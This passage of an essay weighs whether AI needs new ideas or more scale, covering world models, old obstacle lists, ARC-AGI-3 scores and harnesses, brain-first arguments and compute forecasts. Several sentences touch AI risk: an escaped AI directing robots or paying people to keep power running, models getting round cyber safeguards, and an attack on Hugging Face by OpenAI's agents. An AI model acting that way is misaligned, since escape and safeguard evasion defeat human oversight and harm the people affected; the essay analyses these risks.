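A JEPA has an encoder, a network that turns a piece of video into a list of numbers summarising it. A second encoder does the same for what comes next, or for a hidden part of the picture. A third network, the predictor, tries to work out the second summary from the first, and can also take into account an action such as moving a robot's arm. Training reduces the distance between the predicted summary and the real one. Since the networks don't have to reproduce the video itself, the encoders can learn to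 ignore details such as leaves.

If the encoders gave every video the same summary, the prediction would always be perfect but the system would have learned nothing, a failure researchers call collapse. They can prevent it by letting the second encoder follow the first slowly instead of training it directly, or by penalising summaries that vary too little. To act, the system tries out possible actions in the predictor and chooses those that bring the predicted summary closest to the summary of a goal.

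The clearest result so far is V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group at Meta released in 2025. The researchers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of video from robots. It could then control robot arms to pick up and move objects in two laboratories it had no data from, though for the longer movements the researchers had to supply pictures of the intermediate stages. It needed impressively little robot data, which supports LeCun's view that a system can learn most of what it needs by watching. But moving objects is still very far from the human-like intelligence he wants, and LLMs have advanced much further in the meantime.

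Other kinds of world model have done at least as well. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes Dreamer 4, which learned a simulation of the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play and then practised entirely inside it. It became the first program to obtain diamonds without playing the real game during training. Obtaining them takes thousands of decisions in the right order. Dreamer 4 learned most of what it needed about the effects of actions even when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included the players' key presses. EfficientZero V2, which plans ahead in a learned model, beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each. But on Private Eye, where rewards are rare, it scored 100 against about 70,000 for people. Nobody has yet built a world model of this kind that covers as many subjects as an LLM does.

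Self-driving cars help test the claim that world models are the missing capability. Waymo and Tesla both train their driving systems inside learned simulations of the road, yet both systems still need vastly more experience than a teenager does to learn to drive. The June post attributes this to the size of the network in the car. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at most, while the brain has several thousand times as many synapses. If the post is right, cars already have world models and need larger networks. Byrnes doubts this, and the question is open because nobody has put a far larger network in a car.

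LeCun's stronger claim, that human-like intelligence needs world models in place of LLMs, therefore has little direct support. The weaker claim, that LLMs need something like world models for physical work, is more plausible, and the existing programs suggest that much of the remaining work is scaling and engineering. A cyberattack takes place entirely inside computers, so an agent can carry one out without understanding how physical objects behave. Better physical understanding might make a model a more useful laboratory coach, which the novices in the biology trial lacked. A system that had escaped human control would still need its power stations run and its broken chips replaced. It would have to direct robots to do this work, or persuade or pay people to keep doing it.

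## What became of obstacles named in earlier years

Researchers have been listing what AI lacks for decades, and some of the lists are now old enough to check. If most of the gaps they named closed only after someone had a new idea, that is a reason to think today's gaps need breakthroughs too. Today's gaps are weaker evidence that AI needs a breakthrough if most of the earlier ones closed with scale and engineering.

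### Two lists from before GPT-3

getAbstract Journal's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, an interview with Stuart Russell about his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, contains his list of four breakthroughs that human-level AI still required:

- real, rather than superficial, understanding of human language
- the ability of a system to manage its own thinking, so that it thinks about what is useful for the task
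- cumulative learning of concepts and theories, so that it builds on what it knows instead of starting from scratch
- reasoning and planning over long time scales

Russell thought long-term planning mattered most. AlphaGo could look 60 or more moves ahead, but driving to work takes tens of millions of decisions about muscle movements. People cope by thinking at dozens of levels, from a small turn of the steering wheel to a week-long project to a career. The book's list is much the same, except that it groups common sense with language and describes the planning problem as discovering a hierarchy of actions.

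Russell recalled in an interview that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting atomic energy on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction the next day, to show how suddenly a breakthrough can come. He expected progress in AI to depend on new concepts, and in *If We Succeed* (2022) he called it overly optimistic to think that more data or computing power would be enough. He also predicted that within a decade the field would probably swing back from training one large network on everything towards modular systems built on logic and probability, though he admitted that many colleagues disagreed.

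The other list comes from a debate between Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun at New York University in October 2017. Marcus opened with seven points on which they agreed. He recalls in *Some things @GaryMarcus might say* that he sent LeCun the list earlier that day and that LeCun quickly accepted it. They agreed on little else. IEEE Spectrum reported that LeCun wanted to build as little as possible into a system and let it learn the rest, and that Marcus objected.

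*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Demarcations* (Hanssen and Nichele, 2019) reproduces the seven points. Three are not obstacles: AI is in its infancy, machine learning is necessary for AGI, and deep learning is a powerful technique. The other four are that deep learning is not sufficient on its own for cognition, that model-free reinforcement learning is not the answer either, that AI systems need better internal forward models, and that common sense remains "fundamentally unsolved". A model-free system learns which actions tend to score well without learning to predict their consequences. Most people now call a forward model a world model.

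### How the eight obstacles stand now

In the table, "cleared" means current systems do what the list's authors thought AI could not, and "partly cleared" means they do it only under some conditions.

| Obstacle | Named by | Status in December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real understanding of language | Russell | Cleared in practice | Agents turn a goal stated in ordinary words into days of work |
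| Managing its own thinking | Russell | Partly cleared | GPT-6 Astra keeps its own notes and plans, but does far better when software preserves its reasoning |
| Cumulative learning | Russell | Open, except within one task | Models build on earlier discoveries during a task, but their weights stay the same after deployment |
| Long-term reasoning and planning | Russell | Partly cleared | Models finish some week-long tasks that a program can check, but show weak judgment on others |
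| Deep learning is not sufficient on its own | Marcus and LeCun | Open | The leading systems are deep networks, but they rely on ordinary software for memory and tools |
| Model-free reinforcement learning is not the answer | Marcus and LeCun | Partly cleared | Reinforcement learning has brought large gains, but in models that had already learned from text |
| Better forward models | Marcus and LeCun | Partly cleared | Astra works out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games; prediction of the physical world is much less advanced |
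| Common sense | Marcus and LeCun | Partly cleared | Models handle most everyday situations in writing, but robots still struggle in ordinary homes |

Some of these verdicts depend on how the obstacle is worded. Russell asked for "real" understanding of language, and in 2022 he described language systems as brittle and often parrot-like. Someone could still deny that Astra really understands English, but would find it hard to name a practical task that Astra fails for that reason. Cumulative learning would count as partly cleared if learning within a single task were enough.

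*Deep Learning and Artificial General Intelligence* (Świechowski, 2022) gave five reasons to think AGI was far beyond the reach of deep learning. Networks needed too much data, transferred skills badly between tasks, could not reason beyond the patterns they had learned, could not explain themselves, and were easy to fool with specially prepared inputs. Świechowski's example of transfer was that people can read the rules of an unfamiliar board game and then play it. LLMs can now do this too, and Astra can often work out a game without being given the rules. But people can still manipulate models, and Astra's cyber safeguards do not stop every attempt to get round them.

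### ARC-AGI, an obstacle made into a test

François Chollet built the ARC-AGI tests to measure reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For example, each first grid might contain several scattered shapes, and each second grid might contain only the largest, moved to the top left corner. Most people would see the rule after two or three pairs. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers are useless. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles combine several rules.

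The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5, released that July, scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with 135 small games on a 64 by 64 grid. Nobody tells the player the aim or the rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a player has to explore, build a model of how the game works, and decide what to aim for. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 of the games are public, 55 are for competitions, and 55 are for evaluations by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

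The scoring penalizes trial and error, so a model can complete several levels of a game and still score low. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, its score for that level is (*h*/*a*)², up to a limit of 1.15. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, and a game's total cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. If a model completes the first three levels of a six-level game with twice as many actions as the baseline, it gets a quarter of the credit for each, and its total is (1 + 2 + 3) × ¼ ÷ 21, or about 7%.

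When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.37%. On the same standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. ARC Prize also made the scoring easier in the meantime. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline was originally the second-best of ten first-time players, with the score on each level capped at 1, whereas ARC Prize now uses the median player who finished the level. This change explains little of the rise, because even if the median player needed twice as many actions as the second-best, the new baseline would only quadruple a very low score.

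ARC Prize, which designed the ARC-AGI-3 test, had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they could solve the games. That obstacle was gone within six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with OpenAI's own settings, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

### Why Astra has two scores

Astra's other score is 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the model each position and passes on its moves. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. Astra's keep its private reasoning between moves and summarise the history when it gets too long.

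OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much a model's score can depend on the test harness. When OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results, it found that the official harness of the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

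Astra's score depended more on keeping its reasoning than on how long it reasoned. With its reasoning setting at "none", it scored 35.2% on the Standard harness and 96.7% on the Provider Adapter. The second score is 34 points above Astra's best Standard score, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

These settings contain no advice on how to play the games, unlike some hand-built harnesses. With one such harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses made for the test but accepts general settings that are available to every user, if testers report them clearly.

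The gap arises because Astra can work out nearly all the games if software preserves its train of thought, but is much worse at deciding for itself what to write down. OpenAI's engineers did not solve the puzzles for it. Astra's weakness is in managing its own thinking, the second item on Russell's list. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness, and 62.7% is the fair figure for comparing Astra with earlier models. The 99.9% is a better guide to what people can do with Astra, because anyone who uses it, for good or ill, can choose the same settings.

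### Research mathematics and household robots

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of a mathematics test from the research group Epoch AI, with problems meant to be difficult even for specialists. The best score was about 5% in July 2025, and Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later. OpenAI considers the test saturated. The two scores come from different problem sets, because Epoch AI corrected the original 50 problems and now uses 43. Even if half of the original problems had been faulty, removing them would at most have doubled the early score to 10%.

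OpenAI attributes Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which suggests that the model came from the existing paradigm rather than a new one. Outsiders can't confirm this because the company has not published the training details. If the training included an important new idea, the mathematics result would be an example of a breakthrough rather than of scale.

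Household robotics has proved a much more lasting obstacle. Świechowski describes a test, often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine enters an ordinary American house and makes a cup of coffee. It has to find the coffee and a cup, work out how to use an unfamiliar kitchen, and handle everything without breaking or spilling it. There is no good public evidence that any robot can do this reliably in houses it has not seen. LeCun's former group used V-JEPA 2 to control robot arms that could pick up and move objects, which is only a small part of the task.

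### Whether the limitation falls with the test

One reading of this history is that researchers keep overcoming named obstacles without the breakthroughs these were predicted to require. Marcus's January 2018 paper *Deep Learning* suggested that deep learning might be approaching a wall, as he had anticipated in 2012. The field has progressed enormously since then. AI systems have also improved faster on each new version of the ARC-AGI test. The first version went unbeaten for about five years, until OpenAI's o3, whereas the best score on the second rose from 3.0% to 92.5% in fourteen months, and on the third from about 0.4% to 62.7% in six.

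Astra's methods also support this reading. While playing, it invented a shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules of the game and its planned moves. In another setup, which let it run code, it wrote programs for a maze game, including separate ones to find routes, handle combat and predict the movements of patrols. Russell and Marcus both expected AI to need explicit symbols and rules. They may have been right about that, but Astra produced them itself, without the redesign they recommended.

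The opposing reading is that AI systems now pass the tests without having overcome the limitation the tests were meant to detect. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives good reason to be suspicious of high scores. It describes a network with only 7 million weights that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, and another with 76,000 weights that scored 20–34%. GPT-3, by comparison, had 175 billion weights. If networks this small can do fairly well, success on that version required much less general intelligence than its designers hoped.

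Developers can also train for a type of puzzle without seeing the test's exact puzzles. Anthropic built Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, his private set of puzzle games, and found a much smaller improvement over Opus 4.8 than ARC Prize had found on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad result might be an isolated lapse and that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole. Ning agreed that there were broader gains, but said they were far smaller than those on ARC-AGI-3.

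People who hold this second view often point to uneven performance. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto asks how a model that can refute a conjecture by Erdős could solve fewer than one in ten games that ordinary people can beat. This overstates the contrast, because the model's 7.8% is an efficiency score, not the share of games solved. Alberto also says people reliably score above 90%, whereas OpenAI estimates the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low human score, but it based its estimate on the official game logs. Sol also lost its reasoning after every move, which caused much of its trouble.

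Some unevenness in models' skills is harder to dismiss. Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall, and METR's staff found no useful ideas among the new AI tests that models designed for them. These results show that skill at one task does not guarantee skill at a similar one. But developers train models much more heavily on some skills than on others, so the unevenness may not come from a single missing idea.

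The record so far fits the first reading better for puzzles, mathematics and other tasks with a clear score. Astra learned non-public games in fewer actions than people needed, which is close to what Chollet originally said machines could not do. There have been too few successes in physical work, or in work without a clear score, to say that the obstacles there are being overcome.

### How the choice of obstacles distorts the record

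Nobody keeps a complete list of what people once said AI could not do. The lists by Russell and by Marcus and LeCun are easy to find because their authors are famous. People forget obstacles that disappeared quietly and problems that researchers gave up on, so the surviving examples could make progress look slower or faster than it was.

The tests also change. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and human-level AGI as "definitionally a moving target", and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that every version is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". When designers choose tasks that current models fail, scores at launch will always be low. The next version will probably start near zero too, whatever models can do by then, and that score alone will not show that AGI is far away.

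ARC Prize has been fairly open about what a high score would mean. Chollet said in advance that a rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. After Astra's results, ARC Prize called them meaningful progress but did not claim that Astra was AGI, and noted that it had never regarded a perfect score as proof. This is consistent with Chollet's earlier statement, although Semafor's headline made a stronger claim about the test.

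Test designers also prefer tasks that are cheap to run and easy to mark, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. A program can check the answer to a FrontierMath problem, but checking whether a robot has made decent coffee in a hundred different kitchens takes people and money. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world. Famous tests therefore overrepresent the obstacles that current methods were most likely to overcome.

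### What evidence would settle it

The most useful evidence would come from tasks whose format stays secret until developers have finished training a model, and which are chosen without regard to whether earlier models failed them. If models are gaining general ability, their scores on such tasks should rise nearly as much as on the famous ones. The gains should shrink as the tasks become less familiar if developers are mainly teaching models particular formats. Witness is an early attempt at such a test, but Kamradt is right that a test like this would need detailed results from many more games. Companies could also help by disclosing how much of their training material resembles a given test.

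Household robots offer another test of whether progress requires new ideas. If developers could get a robot to work in unfamiliar homes just by giving an existing kind of model more data and computing power, they would have overcome one of the most stubborn obstacles without a breakthrough. If robots kept failing despite heavy investment, that would be evidence of a missing idea, provided their hands and sensors were good enough.

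The distinction may also matter less over time. Ning compares puzzle games with programming, where models first mastered short exercises, then did well in competitions with new problems, and now work as coding agents. Developers may have taught many of those skills one at a time, but the agents can still write software or break into a network. A model that needed separate training for every new kind of task would fall short of Chollet's idea of intelligence, but it could still be dangerous at any task its developers had trained it to do.

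## Whether the brain must be understood first

Developers overcame many of the older obstacles without learning much about the brain. Proponents of the brain-first view claim that this approach will stop short of human-level AI, because reaching it requires a scientific understanding of how brains produce intelligence. If they are right, many steps remain, and nobody can list them because neuroscience has no general theory to derive them from.

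One can argue that the brain must be understood first without claiming that a machine must copy neurons. The brain is the only thing known to have general intelligence, and almost none of the vast number of possible programs would have it. Trial and error can find programs that do well on whatever engineers measure, but engineers who don't know what intelligence consists of may never measure what their programs lack. They could keep collecting impressive partial successes without getting a machine that can do everything a person can, and they would have to study the brain to find out what was missing.

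### Three routes to the software

The best-known version of the argument is a 2011 essay in MIT Technology Review by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves. They were answering Kurzweil's prediction of a "singularity" around 2045, when machines would surpass all human abilities. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) sets out their reasoning in steps. They argued that human-level AI needs the right software as well as faster computers. People could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, by copying a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely by 2045.

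Their argument that the brain won't be understood in time rests on what they called the complexity brake. In most sciences, they argued, learning more about a natural system requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their view that understanding the brain's neural structure "is getting harder as we learn more." They also argued that big discoveries come irregularly and can't be scheduled. One of their examples was the discovery of long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of a connection between neurons.

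Copying a brain also requires knowing how it works, because a scan shows where the parts are but not how they behave. Allen and Greaves compared this with simulating a bird, an example that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reproduces. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, since the programmer would also need to know how the parts work together. They also thought AI research was far from building an equivalent of the brain from scratch, was not speeding up, and would meet its own complexity brake.

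The three routes are less separate than they look. *Existential risk from AI*, a page of extracts from the essay, includes the sentence "Without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software" needed for the singularity. If that is true, building from scratch also requires this understanding, and the three routes reduce to one. The argument then depends on the assumption that engineers can't build an intelligence they don't understand, for which Allen and Greaves gave little evidence. AI Impacts also criticizes the essay for having no measure of progress in either brain science or AI, so a reader can't tell whether slow progress would be too slow to reach the singularity by 2045.

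### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine, and *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes both sides at length. He answered the charge that his exponential trends are not physical laws by pointing out that a gas is predictable although the path of each molecule is not. He thought that individual research projects are similarly unpredictable, while the overall trend is steady. The argument works for the price of computing power, for which he had data, but he had no comparable data on the discovery of ideas.

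He also argued that the brain's inborn design can't contain more information than the genome that specifies it, which he put at tens of millions of bytes. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, so most of its structure must be repetitive. He described the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as about a billion similar pattern-recognising units. Experience adds much more information, but an AI can learn from experience too.

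The biologist PZ Myers had already attacked this kind of reasoning in Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010). He argued that the size of a genome doesn't limit the complexity of the result, because the genome starts a process and many later interactions add information. He wrote that nobody could count the transistors in a processor and conclude that operating systems and computer games must be simple.

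Both men have a point. The code that trains an LLM is far shorter than the list of weights it produces, so a compact design can produce something enormously complicated once it has data to learn from, which favours Kurzweil. But the genome works only inside a living cell that already has the machinery to read it, and engineers have no such cell. A compact design can also be very hard to find, because tens of millions of bytes allow far more possible designs than anyone could ever test.

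Kurzweil denied that he wanted to simulate a brain neuron by neuron without understanding it. He hoped that studying the brain would suggest useful methods, and observed that much of AI had advanced without significant insight into how the brain does similar things. Fifteen years later, that observation fairly describes how LLMs came about, and it has held up better than his more dramatic points.

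### What a circuit does and how it does it

Crabs and lobsters grind their food with teeth in the stomach, and the rhythm of the grinding is set by the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about thirty neurons. Neuroscientists have had its complete wiring diagram for years. They have recorded from its cells and modelled it on computers, but they still can't fully explain how it works. The same neuron can behave very differently in two animals, and a cell's properties change over time.

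Byrnes uses this example in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. He took it from Matthew Cobb's book *The Idea of the Brain* and says he did not check the book's references. He reasons that if thirty neurons are this hard to understand, a full account of the brain's 86 billion could easily take centuries. But an AI developer doesn't need that account, just as a programmer can produce the ganglion's simple rhythm with one line of code without understanding the ganglion.

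Byrnes claims that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what it does and why that helps, then write a program that does the same. Evolution uses whatever is at hand, so a neuron may have dozens of side effects that some other process has come to rely on, but an engineer can ignore them all. Byrnes even expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to understand than the whole nervous system of a 100-neuron worm. Researchers know which human abilities they want to explain, such as holding a conversation and inventing technology, whereas any detail of the worm's nervous system might be an accident or might save the animal's life once in five generations.

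The philosopher Michael Pelczar defends a similar position in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*. He argues that an intelligent artefact needs an arrangement of inputs and outputs comparable to a brain's, whatever happens inside.

Allen and Greaves inferred that the software was far off because the brain becomes more complicated the closer anyone looks. Byrnes's distinction answers that point, since most of the complication may concern how the brain does things. The distinction helps less when nobody can say precisely what the circuit does. "Make a rhythm" is nearly a program, but Byrnes's description of the neocortex, the part of the cortex most involved in thought, is much vaguer. He describes it as a fairly uniform machine that learns patterns, builds a predictive model and chooses actions that increase reward, and he adds that it uses some techniques "we already understand,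 and others we don't". He called his belief that a few decades would be enough a gut feeling, and acknowledged that many people who know more neuroscience disagree. He therefore thinks we need an account of one learning algorithm rather than a full science of the brain, but getting that account could still take a breakthrough.

### Birds and aeroplanes

Kokotajlo also used the comparison with birds, but reached the opposite conclusion from Allen and Greaves. He wrote *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, a Center on Long-Term Risk essay, when the largest neural networks were about a thousandth the size of the brain. In it, he imagines two debates between an optimist and a sceptic, one about AI and one about flight in the late 1800s. The AI optimist thinks a large enough neural network will match the brain, and the flight optimist thinks a light enough engine will get a winged machine off the ground.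 The sceptics reply with lists of things that brains or birds do and machines can't. People built aeroplanes even though nobody in the 1800s knew how birds soared without flapping or kept their balance.

To test the comparison, Kokotajlo's assistant collected figures on the power and weight of early engines. Aeroplanes arrived at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. Kokotajlo concluded that the Wright brothers' insights determined who flew first but not in which decade. With engines a hundred times as powerful for their weight, even a clumsy design would have flown.

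He also thinks the brain would look just as it does now even if a simple network ten times its size were all that intelligence needed. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make birth harder, and a childhood ten times longer would expose children to predators for longer. Evolution would therefore produce a small, efficient and complicated brain even if a large, simple one could do the same job. If brains would be complicated in either case, their complexity is almost no evidence about how hard AI is.

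This is a strong reply to anyone who argues from complexity alone, but Kokotajlo is cautious about extending it further. He calls flight weak evidence because it is a single case, and he wants someone to study other inventions with an obvious counterpart in nature. His engine data are also incomplete, and many of the steam-engine figures include the weight of the whole locomotive.

Kokotajlo also explained how to repair the sceptic's argument. The sceptic has to name a property of the brain, show that AI probably can't do without it, and show that developers won't find it soon after they can train networks of the brain's size. His example was learning from little data. If a machine needed vast experience to learn to run a company, the world would change before it had learned the job. Kokotajlo thought this was a good argument but wasn't persuaded, because people in 1895 could have said something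 similar about birds' energy efficiency or steering. Aircraft turned out not to need a bird's energy efficiency, and control was easier than people had feared.

Since then, networks have come much closer to the brain's size, and they have gained abilities much as his optimist predicted.

### Abilities that nobody understands

A search can produce something its makers don't understand. Evolution produced the human brain without understanding anything. In 1996 the engineer Adrian Thompson had a computer evolve a circuit on a reprogrammable chip to tell two tones apart. As Byrnes describes it, the circuit used only 37 logic gates, which seemed too few for the task. It used the components in ways no engineer would plan, including what looked like electrical interference between them, and it behaved differently on another chip of the same type. Thompson did not try to explain in his paper how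 it worked.

Machine learning routinely produces working systems that nobody fully understands. Cold Takes, the blog of the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky, contrasts it with programming, where someone has to write out every step. Training requires only a way to tell whether the result is good. Nobody wrote instructions for GPT-6 Astra to play unfamiliar games, and nobody can fully trace how it does so.

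Allen and Greaves's assumption is therefore false as a general rule. A defender of the brain-first claim can still reply that evolution had hundreds of millions of years and an entire planet to work with, so search without understanding is possible but would take too much computation. The amount it would take can be estimated.

### Replacing understanding with computation

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used her biological anchors method to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, one that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She then estimated when somebody would be able to afford that much. She measured computation in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Training GPT-3 had taken about 10^23 FLOPs.

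Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, so Cotra based six guesses on biology. Epoch AI lists all six, three of which are variations on the same idea.

| Anchor | Computation that training would need | In numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain does from birth to age 32 | About 10^24 FLOP |
| Neural network (three versions) | Enough to train a network with roughly the brain's processing power | Depends on whether feedback takes seconds, hours to weeks, or years |
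| Genome | Enough to train a network with one weight per byte of the human genome, by a process like evolution | About 750 million weights |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | About 10^41 FLOP |

The lifetime figure is a common estimate of the brain's speed, 10^15 FLOP per second, multiplied by the billion seconds in 32 years. For evolution, Cotra multiplied 10^16 seconds by 10^25 FLOP per second for all animals alive at once, most of them tiny worms called nematodes.

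The neural network anchors multiply three quantities:

*C* = *F* × *H* × *D*

*C* is the total computation, *F* is the FLOP the network uses per second of experience, *D* is the number of training examples, and *H* is the horizon, the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network has helped. If feedback takes an hour instead of a second, training takes 3,600 times as much computation, and if it takes a year, about 32 million times as much. Cotra gave these three anchors 65% of the weight, according to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. The other anchors shared 25%, and she kept the last 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low.

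Even the evolution anchor is not a secure upper limit on the computation needed. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects the objections. A computer would also have to simulate the environment in which animals evolved, which might bring the total to 10^45 FLOP, or to 10^60 if the simulation followed every molecule on Earth. Evolution may also have been lucky, since we could exist to observe its success only on a planet where it succeeded, however unlikely that was. However, evolution searches inefficiently, and engineers can probably do much better. One critic, Marius Hobbhahn, would give the anchor only 3% of the weight.

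Cotra's median date fell in the 2050s. By February 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, thought that was about twenty years too late. His *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to the growth rate of effective computation, which combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected effective computation to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold, because the computing power used in training grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithms became three times as efficient each year. Cotra had expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year. She had started from a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year, and then lowered that figure. She had also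 warned that she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

Alexander puts the gap at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion, so small differences in yearly growth matter. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would close the gap in almost 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold would close it in under 12. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025, the model's estimate for AGI moved to 2030.

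The reassessment corrects the estimate of how fast developers are approaching the target, but it doesn't show that the target is right. The simplest version of the lifetime anchor has already failed. GPT-4 was not AGI, though by a common estimate it took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, twenty times what a brain uses in 32 years. Cotra never put much weight on that anchor.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports a harder objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra estimated that existing algorithms were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. By his account, she based this largely on comparisons between other inventions and nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, whatever had happened in machine learning. The estimate therefore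 hardly depends on how many ideas are missing, which is what the brain-first claim is about. The method's success in forecasting growth since 2020 shows that progress has come from more computation and better algorithms, without a theory of the brain, but it is still an assumption that more of the same will be enough.

### Copying the principles of the neocortex

Some people reject the claim that the brain must be understood first but still expect the missing ideas to come from the brain, because the neocortex looks so uniform. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle found the same basic arrangement of cells across it, in areas that handle sight, touch and language. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts the view that the brain is a messy collection of specialised mechanisms that evolved separately with the view that a single general learning algorithm accounts for most of what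 it does. If the second view is right, AI developers have only one algorithm to find.

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer maker Palm and then the neuroscience company Numenta, argues in *A Thousand Brains* (2021) that the neocortex consists of about 150,000 similar columns. In his account, each column learns its own models of objects, using something like a map of where their parts are, and the columns agree on what they are perceiving through a kind of vote. He wants engineers to copy these principles but not the rest of the brain. No public evidence shows that a system built this way can rival LLMs.

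Hawkins sees little danger in a machine that has only the equivalent of a neocortex. He argues that fear, ambition and the urge to survive come from older parts of the brain, so the machine would not inherit them. He compares its model of the world to a map, which has no goals of its own, though a general can use it to plan a massacre and a trader can use it to plan a journey.

That is true of a map, but people want machines that get things done, and somebody has to give those machines goals. Carlsmith's worry about badly chosen goals applies even if the machines have no inherited drives. The attack on Hugging Face is also hard to reconcile with Hawkins's reassurance, since OpenAI's agents had no evolved instincts.

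### One learning algorithm, and little warning

Byrnes agrees with Hawkins that the neocortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm, and thinks this algorithm is what LLMs lack, but he completely disagrees with Hawkins about the danger. A brain-like system needs a source of reward to direct its learning. In people, that source lies largely in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which also produce social instincts such as compassion. Byrnes doubts that developers need to understand those instincts to build AGI, but thinks understanding them would help a great deal in making it safe. He expects them to be much harder to work out than the neocortex, so he thinks developers could build AGI long before they know how to make it care about people.

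He also expects it to arrive suddenly, which he calls "foom and doom". Once a new brain-like paradigm does anything impressive that LLMs can't, he thinks superintelligence might be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away. The forecast *AI 2027* puts the equivalent gap at millions of person-years. One of his reasons is that eight billion people have nearly the same brain design, and any of them can learn industrial design or medicine without an engineer adapting their brain to it. A machine running a similar algorithm to the brain's wouldn't need separate development for each job either. Another reason is that neuroscientists have already published about 100,000 papers on the details, which he thinks would quickly supply any missing refinements once somebody had the outline.

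He estimates that more than 95% of people who work on AI safety and governance think LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence. Some of them have answered him in detail. One objection is that a simple core doesn't mean quick development. The main ideas behind LLMs would fit in thirty pages, but turning them into today's systems took years. An early brain-like algorithm would probably be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times as much computation as a brain, and developers would combine it with LLMs, so its abilities would grow gradually and in public. Evolution also works by small improvements, each useful by itself, which suggests that half-finished versions of the algorithm would have some use.

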